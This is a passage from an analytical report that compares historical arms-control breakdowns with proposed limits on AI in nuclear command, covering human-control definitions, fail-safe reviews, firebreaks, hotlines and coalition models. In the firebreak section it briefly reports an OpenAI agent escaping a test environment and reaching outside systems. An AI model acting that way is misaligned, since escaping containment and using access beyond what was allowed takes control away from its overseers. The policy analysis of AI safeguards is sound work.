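Britain, France and the United States kept to the limit of 35,000 tons per battleship for three and a half years after Japan gave notice of withdrawal. In March 1936 they signed a new treaty in London that dropped the caps on whole fleets but kept this limit on each ship. It also limited guns to 14 inches, rising to 16 if Japan did not accept the lower figure by April 1937. Japan refused, and the Americans switched their next battleships to 16-inch guns, while Britain kept 14-inch guns on a class it had already designed. Early in 1938 Japan declined to say whether it was building larger ships, and that June the three countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

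Japan began building the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937. Foreign spies could count such ships more easily than they could measure them. American intelligence underestimated the *Yamato* for much of the war.

The limits failed partly because Japan left and partly because Germany was rearming. In March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice, the US Congress had voted to build the American fleet up to treaty limits it had never reached, so some of the later shipbuilding would have happened even if Japan had stayed.

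### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Article I allows germs and toxins in types and quantities justified for peaceful or protective work, so equipment used legally to make vaccines can also make banned weapons.

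Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat and expanded its weapons work, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States questioned that explanation in 1980, and in January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention. Much better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the ban took effect.

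The United States never restarted its own biological weapons programme, probably mainly because American leaders did not think they needed the weapons. President Nixon had renounced them in November 1969, before the convention existed, and nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack. The Reagan administration put more money into vaccines and other defences instead. Ignorance of Soviet violations explains the decision only in part, because Washington publicly accused Moscow of breaking the convention for much of the 1980s.

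Some people in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought the United States was secretly violating the Biological Weapons Convention and that they were only keeping up. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured US sites in December 1991 and found none.

### The missile treaty that both sides left

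The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, and each could inspect the other's sites until 2001.

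By March 2005, Russia's defence minister had raised the idea of leaving the INF Treaty with his American counterpart, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection of posts by nuclear specialists. Russia stayed in, but probably began secret work on a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, at about the same time. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the American account of how Russia disguised the tests. Russian crews first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. They then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

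US intelligence had noticed suspicious activity by 2008. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. Russia denied any violation. After Washington published the missile's designation in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile existed but said a test at maximum range had covered less than 480 kilometres. The treaty's dispute commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling the dispute. American allies were also slow to commit themselves. According to a NATO timeline (2019), they declared in July 2018 that Russia appeared to be violating the treaty and supported the American finding that December.

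The United States stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* quotes one reason for staying, which Stephen Rademaker, a former Bush administration official, gave Congress in July 2014. He argued that Russia clearly wanted to leave, so an American exit would reward it, and that Russia alone should bear the political consequences of ending the treaty.

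In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures against those who had built the missile and began treaty-compliant research on an American equivalent. It promised to drop both if Russia complied. Ten months later, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. At a last meeting in January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile, but the United States insisted that Russia destroy it. Both countries suspended the treaty on February 2, and it lapsed on August 2, 2019.

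Military need only partly explains the US withdrawal. Early in 2017 the incoming defence secretary, James Mattis, said that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". He was more worried that tolerating it could erode other arms control agreements. The Congressional Research Service (2019) adds that Trump also complained that the treaty did not limit China, so the United States left partly because of a country that had not violated it.

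The United States left the treaty about 14 years after Russia probably began its secret work. In the earlier model of delayed retaliation, with one-year rounds, a delay that long would tempt any government whose patience (δ) was below about 0.95 to cheat. Compliance also delayed American missile programmes. Defence Secretary Mark Esper said in 2019 that they were at an early stage because the country had "scrupulously complied", according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

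Some restraint outlived the treaty. In 2019 Putin promised not to deploy missiles the treaty had banned in any region until American ones arrived there. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, explains that NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. But NATO also said it would not mirror Russia and did not intend to place new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The first American programmes were for conventional missiles.

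In 2024 the US Army took its Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines for exercises. On August 4, 2025, Russia's foreign ministry announced that the conditions for its moratorium no longer existed, according to TASS, the state news agency. By April 2026 Russia had twice used the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile, in Ukraine (Gray, 2026, *NATO criticises Russian and Chinese nuclear stances, urges cooperation with US*). Germany agreed to buy Tomahawks in July (Bulleri, 2026, *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA*). Each side could cite the other's latest deployment as a reason for its own.

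### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned the production, possession and use of chemical weapons since April 1997, and the OPCW, an organisation in The Hague, inspects its members. Syria had not joined by August 21, 2013, when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin within four weeks. The United States threatened to attack Syria, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria became the convention's 190th member that October and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy.

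Syria then broke the treaty it had just joined. International investigators found that government forces had used chlorine in 2014 and 2015 and sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Three days after the sarin attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. It struck again with Britain and France in April 2018, after an attack in Douma. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation that had assigned the blame. In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

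No member is known to have rebuilt a chemical arsenal in response. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023, almost ten years after Ghouta, and the convention now has 193 members. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, but Western governments accuse it of keeping a secret programme, citing the 2018 poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in England.

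Syria's attacks gave the other members little reason to abandon their own restraint, though, because chemical weapons would have added little to what the United States or Britain could already do to Syria. Israel had more to fear from Syrian gas, but it has never ratified the convention and does not discuss whether it has such weapons.

During the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, Iraq repeatedly used chemical weapons against Iranian troops, although the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use. Most of the world condemned gas, but Iran was facing it on the battlefield and got little help from other governments. In 1998, Iran told members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that it had developed a limited chemical weapons capability of its own during the war.

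### Why five countries wanted mines again

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Members may not use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. China, Russia and the United States never joined.

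The Mine Ban Treaty still seems to have influenced some states outside it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the United States stopped producing new mines and used banned ones only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also transferred none until 2024, when it supplied some to Ukraine.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined the Mine Ban Treaty between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012, all knowing that Russia was outside it. They stayed for 11 years after 2014, when, by Ukraine's account, Russia began using mines extensively in Ukraine. In March 2025 the Baltic and Polish ministers jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April. All five states gave formal notice that summer. Poland's exit, the last, took effect on February 20, 2026. No other humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost so many members.

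Russia's neighbours had changed their view of mines even though Russia's relationship to the treaty was the same. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, examines Finland's decision. It identifies political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy, as factors, but gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, drawn from the war in Ukraine.

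Finland plans to restart domestic landmine production in 2028 and buy a million mines for €100 million, according to Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, contrasts this purchase with the country's campaign for international control of AI.

The remaining members responded mildly to the exits, expressing "regret" at their meeting in December 2025. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered this too weak. Ukraine had announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during the war, and the members responded more firmly, declaring that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine has been using mines anyway, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

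The five states that left the mine ban treaty still tried to appear law-abiding. Bjertén and Varella (2025) report in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* that all five abstained on the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty but affirmed their commitment to humanitarian law or mine clearance, and that Finland promised not to lay mines in peacetime. Bjertén and Varella object that states cannot pick which rules to follow and when.

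So far only states in Russia's neighbourhood have left the treaty. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign against mines, counted 166 members before the withdrawals. Five states then left and Lebanon later joined, bringing the total to 162 in November 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. But some non-members are becoming less restrained. In December 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on American use of mines.

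### Rivalry, usefulness and condemnation

The table compares the five cases. In the last column, time is measured from when the restrained states faced an open withdrawal, a public accusation or a known attack.

| What states restrained | Who defected or stayed out | How soon others knew | What the restrained states did | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships (1922; 5 parties) | Japan gave notice in 1934 | At once, though not the size of its new ships | Signed a looser treaty, then raised its limits | About three and a half years |
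| Biological weapons (in force 1975; almost 190 parties) | The Soviet Union, in secret | Public suspicion after 5 years, admission after 17 | Accused Moscow and improved defences | Still in place |
| Land-based missiles of intermediate range (1987; mainly the US and Russia) | Russia; China was never a party | US concern by 2008, public accusation in 2014 | Protested, imposed economic measures, then left | Five years |
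| Chemical weapons (in force 1997; 193 parties) | Syria, first as an outsider and then as a member | Within weeks | Sent inspectors, launched air strikes and suspended Syria's vote | Still in place |
| Anti-personnel mines (in force 1999; 162 parties) | Russia, China and the US never joined; Russia used mines in Ukraine | Russia's absence was always public | Five countries near Russia left and the rest stayed | 11 years for the five after 2014; still in place elsewhere |

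Battleships are the clearest example of restraint failing when a rival has a useful weapon. Britain and the United States could not let Japan build much larger ships without risking their position in the Pacific. Land mines are another example, since the countries that left the mine ban treaty were those with the most reason to fear a Russian invasion. Norway is an exception because it borders Russia and stayed in the treaty, although that border is short and far in the north, and Norway helped to create the treaty.

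The history of biological weapons shows that a direct rival can cheat on an enormous scale without the other side copying it, if the other side sees little use for the weapon. The missile treaty fits this pattern less well, because the United States left over a missile that its own defence secretary thought gave Russia no great advantage. A sense of unfairness and worry about China must have mattered too.

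Mines also make it possible to separate the effect of a weapon's usefulness from the effect of condemnation. Critics had condemned mines for almost thirty years, yet five democracies that care about their reputations left the mine ban treaty once they thought they needed the weapons. Condemnation probably affected how they left, with formal notice and public justification, more than whether they left. Iran's chemical programme also suggests that perceived need can outweigh condemnation.

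A weapon's usefulness is hard to judge in advance. A researcher writing in 2012, when Finland joined the Mine Ban Treaty, might well have classed mines as having little use and predicted that the treaty would hold. Thirteen years later, the same researcher could have classed them as useful and been right again. Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons is better evidence, because he made it before any treaty banned them.

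The form of the agreement also affected what happened when a state left. One government's notice ended the Washington treaty for all five navies, and either of the two main parties could end the missile treaty. By contrast, the Mine Ban Treaty could lose 3 per cent of its members and continue. With only nine nuclear-armed states, a single defection would matter a good deal, but no rule ends the other eight states' promises when one government abandons its own.

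### How often states leave treaties

Withdrawals from treaties are fairly rare. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Most of those agreements had nothing to do with weapons, so the count is weak evidence of how governments behave when they fear an attack.

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas looked more closely at unravelling in *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), a study of 493 international organisations since 1945. They found about 200 withdrawals, few of them explained by nationalism at home. States were more likely to leave when their preferences diverged from those of the other members, and there were signs that one departure made others more likely. This gives some support to the pessimistic view that restraint will unravel. But a state that leaves an organisation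 mostly just stops attending meetings and paying fees, and its departure does not threaten the other members' survival.

Both studies also miss states that secretly break an agreement without leaving it. The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention but never left it, so it would count as a loyal member throughout. Syria would count as a new member at the time it was breaking the chemical weapons ban. The promises on human control of nuclear weapons would not appear in such data because there is no treaty to leave. Panke and Petersohn's comparison of six norms does not depend on formal exits, but it covers too few cases to yield a rate.

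The five cases here also cannot establish how often restraint collapses. They are well known partly because something dramatic happened. Including the Antarctic Treaty, which has kept military bases off a continent since 1961, would make restraint look more durable. The Open Skies Treaty on observation flights would make it look weaker, since the United States left in 2020 and Russia left a year later. Even if the five cases were a random sample, two collapses would be consistent with a true rate from about 5 to 85 per cent.

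### How closely nuclear command resembles these cases

Biological weapons are the closest parallel on verification, because a rival could hide a breach behind permitted work for years. But the United States under Nixon could give them up easily because it had nuclear weapons, a stronger deterrent. A country has no stronger deterrent than its nuclear forces, so a government that came to believe its retaliation depended on automation would find restraint much harder than Nixon did.

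The missile dispute resembles limit-testing, since Russia developed a banned missile through tests that each looked legal. But 500 kilometres is a clear limit, and Washington could demand a specific remedy, the destruction of the missile and its launchers. If China accused the United States of automating its launch decisions, the United States would have nothing comparable to destroy. The 2018 complaint about China applies more directly, since a strict promise among Britain, France and the United States could fail because of a country that never made it.

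Navies compare their fleets much as nuclear planners might compare how fast each country can respond. But the Washington Naval Treaty openly gave Japan a lower rank, which became a grievance in Tokyo. A rule requiring human control applies equally to every country, at least on paper, so a government would find it harder to call it humiliating.

Syria's chemical attacks left victims, witnesses and samples that laboratories could test, but an automated launch system leaves no such evidence unless it fires. The countries that bombed Syria also did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. They would if they bombed a nuclear-armed state, so the likely penalties for such a state are condemnation and sanctions.

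Finland's reasoning about mines could appeal to a nuclear-armed state with a small arsenal. Finland has a small population, a powerful neighbour and recent evidence of how that neighbour fights. But mines mostly endanger people in the country that lays them, so Finland can present them as its own affair. A mistaken nuclear launch would kill people in other countries, whose governments would have far more reason to object.

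Most of these weapons also took years to appear after a state gave up its restraint. The *Yamato* entered service seven years after Japan gave notice, the Typhon reached the Philippines almost five years after the missile treaty lapsed, and Finland will start producing mines three years after deciding to leave. These delays gave other countries time to watch and reconsider. Connecting new software to an old nuclear command network and testing it would also take years, but a state that had already installed an automatic mode could switch it on in a day.

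These precedents suggest that restraint on AI for warning and planning is about as fragile as the battleship limits were, because rivals value such software and hardly anyone condemns it. Restraint on launch authority looks more like the ban on biological weapons, at least for countries with nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea. A country without such submarines might give up automated launch, as Finland gave up landmines in 2012, and then change its mind after watching another country's war, as Finland did after Russia invaded Ukraine.

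## Measures that could keep a divided regime together

The models used so far suggest four ways to keep a restrained state from changing its mind about automation, as Finland did about landmines. Governments could reduce what a state gains by automating, ease the pressure from rivals that have automated, make defection more damaging to a state's standing, or detect breaches sooner. Most current proposals do one or two of these.

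### The Rome appeal

Many of the proposals appear in a declaration adopted in July 2026 by more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and experts from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The Vatican hosted the first two days of the meeting, and participants signed the text in Rome on July 16 (CADE, 2026, *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI*).

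The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, so that "meaningful human control is maintained". It also asks states to review their own safeguards, give leaders more time, move away from launch on warning, improve crisis communications and prevent cyberattacks on nuclear command.

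The appeal did not define recklessness or human control. A treaty using those terms would be about as vague as the existing promises, since every government thinks its own use of AI is careful. Clarke's account, published in September, mentions no government response, and no nuclear-armed government seems to have responded publicly since. If the appeal has any effect, it will probably be because governments adopt some of its smaller requests.

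### Making a breach easier to recognise

A definition of human control would give other governments a specific standard to hold a state to. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a European Leadership Network commentary by Nikita Gryazin, proposes that, at a minimum, decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

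This test gives clearer answers than the national promises do. A display that showed a single recommended strike beside a countdown would fail if the leader had no time to ask for alternatives. Software that rates threats would pass only if officers could find out why a rating was high. Filtering is harder to judge, because nobody can challenge the removal of an alert they never saw.

A state could write such a definition into its own doctrine without waiting for other states. If several did, governments could agree more quickly that one of them had broken it, and that state's allies would find it harder to make excuses for it.

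The main objection is that states may never agree on the wording. Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing autonomous conventional weapons for more than ten years, and their expert group's working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still had part of the basic definition in brackets. Reaching Critical Will (2025) describes a debate that September over what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant. New technology could also make a precise definition obsolete, although a rule about having time to disregard advice should stay useful longer than a list of permitted programs.

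Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and the safeguards on those tools, with independent audits. The United States already discloses a little. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI was "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped to analyse large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). But a rival would want to know whether it rates missile warnings or drafts nuclear options. A government could answer those questions with a yes or no, without describing the software.

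Any state could start reporting on its own how it uses AI in nuclear operations, and let auditors with security clearances check its reports. But rivals would have little reason to trust auditors they had not chosen, and an honest report might alarm them. If the United States reported that AI rated its missile warnings and Russia reported nothing, the United States would look like the worse offender despite being more open. States would find it easier to keep reporting if rivals published their reports at the same time.

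### What a state can do alone

In a *fail-safe review*, a state searches its own nuclear forces for ways a weapon could be used by accident, by mistake or without permission. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants these reviews to be comprehensive, independent and repeated. It argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and could be tested adequately, but that neither assumption may hold for AI. Gryazin wants reviewers to check whether anyone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process.

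The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a joint statement with four other organisations, recommends reviews partly because they need no negotiation, treaty or verification. Its signatories, who include a former Pakistani army chief and a former head of India's Strategic Forces Command, asked the five recognised nuclear powers to consider endorsing the idea together around the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that began in April. In November the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) listed a commitment to reviews among useful results the Shenzhen summit could produce, but the leaders' declaration did not mention reviews.

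In the nine-state model, a review would change a government's estimate of its net loss from automating. If reviewers found that a common sensor fault could fool the new software, the government would expect greater losses from accidents. A small change can be enough to stop the cascade, as it was when State C was slightly more cautious.

A secret review does nothing to reassure rivals, though, and it could lead to more automation if reviewers concluded that tired officers were the weakest part of the system and recommended replacing them. Reviewers might also lack the knowledge to assess the system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

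A *firebreak* is a barrier that stops an AI system from taking certain actions, regardless of its conclusions. Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated firebreaks against actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Gryazin wants several layers of firebreaks to keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their authorised role. He cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached outside systems, but adds that this does not show that such a model could break into nuclear command.

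Engineers could let a planning model read warning data but give it no connection to the equipment that transmits launch orders. A state can do this alone and has good reason to, whatever its rivals do.

Keeping targeting software from proposing strikes on an enemy's nuclear command posts during a conventional war would be harder. The software can avoid only the sites it can identify, and an enemy that listed its command posts would be revealing targets. Firebreaks also do not prevent bad advice, since a president misled by a model's output can still order a nuclear strike. And by making AI tools safer, firebreaks could encourage a state to use more of them.

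Giving leaders more time to decide addresses the demand for automation more directly. Kimball, Gryazin and the Rome participants all want states to move away from prompt retaliation. A president could plan to wait out an attack and retaliate afterwards. A state could also *de-alert* its forces, which means making them slower to launch, for example by storing warheads apart from missiles.

A president who does not plan to fire before the warheads land gains nothing from the seven minutes that a machine could save on Blair's timeline. Reducing the gain from cheating helps restraint last even if nobody can inspect the software. In the earlier model of delayed retaliation, if the payoff from cheating fell from 5 to 3.5, a government with a patience (δ) of 0.8 would still hold back if its rival took up to seven rounds to notice a breach, rather than three.

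A state with submarines hidden at sea could give its leaders more time to decide whether to launch, even if its rivals did not do the same. The usual objection is that it might lose its land-based missiles before it could use them. De-alerting, such as removing warheads from missiles, also creates a danger in a crisis, because the first state to reattach its warheads would seem to be preparing an attack, and its rival would hurry to do the same. A plan to wait before launching avoids that problem, but rivals cannot see whether a president means to follow it. More time also does not help a leader who expects to die in the first few minutes of an attack. That leader would gain more from a protected deputy with the authority to retaliate.

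### Hotlines, notices and visits

Other measures need at least two governments to take part. Gryazin proposes testing existing hotlines regularly, creating new ones where none exist, and adding procedures for AI incidents and cyberattacks. He also wants states to announce exercises that involve autonomous systems. His model is the Vienna Document, a European agreement from the end of the Cold War under which states exchange military information and give notice of large manoeuvres. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the United States and China to set up better crisis channels and to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, as each already does with Russia.

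Such contacts would mainly reduce the pressure from mistaken suspicion. In an earlier example, State B automated once it thought there was more than a 50 per cent chance that State A had secretly done so. Suppose that an odd exercise raises B's estimate to 60 per cent. A then explains the exercise over a hotline, giving details that an honest state would be twice as likely as a cheating state to provide. B's estimate should fall to about 43 per cent, so B would hold back.

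The weakness is that a rival can lie, leave the phone unanswered, or use the talks as a bargaining chip. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia has tied further progress on reducing nuclear risks to a change in US support for Ukraine.

China and the United States are also discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, as Atwood and Winkie first reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). China raised the idea, and the talks have covered US national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of the same news, adds that Washington is willing to discuss test sites too. But China still refuses any talks that might limit the growth of its arsenal, and Trump and Xi did not discuss the visits when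 they met in September.

Visits to test sites might help with the dispute over China's alleged nuclear test. They would reveal almost nothing about AI, because inspectors would see laboratories rather than command posts, and even in a command post they could not rule out hidden software. At best, officials who had met in person might be more willing to believe each other over a hotline.

The measures that a state can adopt alone are mostly ones that its rivals cannot check:

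| Measure | Main effect in the models | Can one state adopt it alone? | What rivals could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of human control | More standing lost; shorter delay | Yes | The wording, but hardly the practice |
| Reports and audits | Shorter delay | Yes | The report, but not what it leaves out |
| Fail-safe reviews | Usually a smaller expected gain from automating | Yes | Only what the state publishes |
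| Firebreaks | Fewer accidents, but perhaps more automation | Mostly | Very little |
| Longer decision time | Smaller gain from automating | Yes, most easily with submarines | Stored warheads, but not a plan to wait |
| Hotlines and notices | Less pressure from mistaken suspicion | No | The messages themselves |
| Site visits | Less pressure, indirectly | No | The sites visited |

### Pledges that depend on rivals

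A government that fears being the only one to hold back could make a *conditional commitment*, a pledge that takes effect only when named rivals join. The current promises of human control are not conditional. The United States made its pledge first and then invited China and Russia to match it. Under a conditional pledge, the United States might promise that no AI model would set the confidence rating in a missile warning, starting on the day China and Russia promised the same.

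A pledge that binds each state only once the others have signed removes much of the risk in the stag hunt, because no hunter has to stay at his post until the others have agreed to stay at theirs. Such a pledge could also help states return to restraint together, as G, H and I would have to do in the model if all nine had automated. If it took effect only when all three had signed, each could sign safely, provided it could check that the others had switched off their systems.

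The drawback of requiring named rivals to ratify a treaty before it takes effect is that each of them gets a veto. The nuclear test ban, for example, is still not in force after 30 years because nine required ratifications are missing. A lower threshold, such as any five of the nine nuclear-armed states, would avoid the veto. But the United States would be very unlikely to accept new limits that Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Israel could bring into force without Russia or China.

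A state that makes a conditional pledge also reveals when it will stop complying. If the United States promised to keep humans in charge of launch only while Russia did so, a false report about Russia could end both promises. The United States has little to gain from automated launch, so a condition would weaken a restraint that it would probably keep on its own. Conditions make more sense for new limits on warning and planning software, where holding back alone could put a state at a disadvantage.

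### Why large coalitions are hard to sustain

Including as many states as possible may not be best. The economist Scott Barrett called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider by joining. In his 1994 paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, he found that such an agreement can keep many members only when it achieves little more than countries would have achieved without it. When cooperation would bring large gains, few countries stay, because each can enjoy the others' efforts without making its own.

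A simple example in the spirit of Barrett's model shows why. Suppose each of the nine nuclear-armed states chooses an amount of restraint, r. Every unit is worth 1 to each of the nine, because it makes a mistaken war less likely, but it costs the restrained state r²/2. A state acting alone chooses an r of 1, since any more would cost it more than it gained. In a coalition of k members, each also counts the others' gains and chooses an r of k. A member's payoff is then:

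k² + (9 − k) − k²/2

The first two terms are the total restraint of members and of outsiders, and the last is the member's own cost. A state that leaves returns to r = 1, and the remaining members reduce their r to k − 1.

| Members (k) | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves | Does the coalition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 8.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 10.5 | 10.5 | Barely |
| 4 | 13.0 | 14.5 | No |
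| 9 | 40.5 | 64.5 | No |

With no agreement, each of the nine states gets a payoff of 8.5. In a full coalition, each would get nearly five times as much, but no coalition of more than three states holds together. If one of four members leaves, the other three reduce their restraint from 4 to 3 each. The state that leaves loses 6 units of safety, but its burden from restraint falls by 7.5. The remaining members could threaten a harsher response, but carrying it out would hurt them too, so the departing state might not believe the threat.

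Barrett was writing about pollution and assumed identical countries, whereas nuclear-armed states differ. An agreement between China and the United States would affect far more people than one between France and Israel. Most states would also give up little by accepting restraint on launch authority, so a promise limited to that could probably keep all nine as members, although it would change little. Limits on warning and planning software look more like Barrett's example. A coalition that adopted those limits might grow if members received something that outsiders did not, such as shared data on missile launches.

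### How the autonomous-weapons talks ended

A recent attempt to set a universal rule on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

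*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the week. A clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, which meant that states had not agreed on them. On Friday a new draft referred to a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" that might not be binding.

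The draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" at about two on Saturday morning. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. An expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write a text, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

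As the conference was ending, the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026), while Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". The change in the group's mandate partly supports the Swiss view. Since 2023 the group had only been supposed to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (CCW, 2025), but now it must write the instrument itself. That is a modest gain for three years of talks, and the United States and Russia can still block a binding result.

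Consensus would probably do the same to a rule on nuclear command, because the states with the most to give up would decide how far it went. Voting avoids the veto, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the resolution that the UN General Assembly passed by vote in December 2025. A narrow rule may still be easier to agree on than the Geneva talks suggest, because armies want autonomous drones for wars they are fighting now, while few governments seem to want a machine that can launch nuclear missiles.

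### Two countries or all of them

China and the United States could sign an agreement without other states. Kimball urged Trump and Xi to begin talks on AI in nuclear systems at their September summit. The two governments could start with the Nuclear Threat Initiative's crisis channels and test notices, then agree on what a leader must know about an AI-generated warning. If this eased China's fear of American automation, India might feel less pressure from China, and Pakistan less from India.

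Such an agreement would leave out Russia, which has more nuclear weapons than China and has already built equipment for automatic retaliation. American planners would have to accept limits on software that they also need against Russia. The missile treaty with Russia ended partly because it did not limit China, and an agreement with China could fail for a similar reason. Limits on launch authority would be less likely to fail this way, since the United States has little reason to copy Russia's system.

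A universal rule gives many more governments grounds to condemn a defector than a bilateral agreement does, but it does little to reassure a particular rival. The two approaches can support each other, as when the General Assembly's resolution cited Biden and Xi's 2024 statement. A new bilateral agreement would be a better model for others if it covered AI's role in warnings and options as well as in the final decision to use nuclear weapons.
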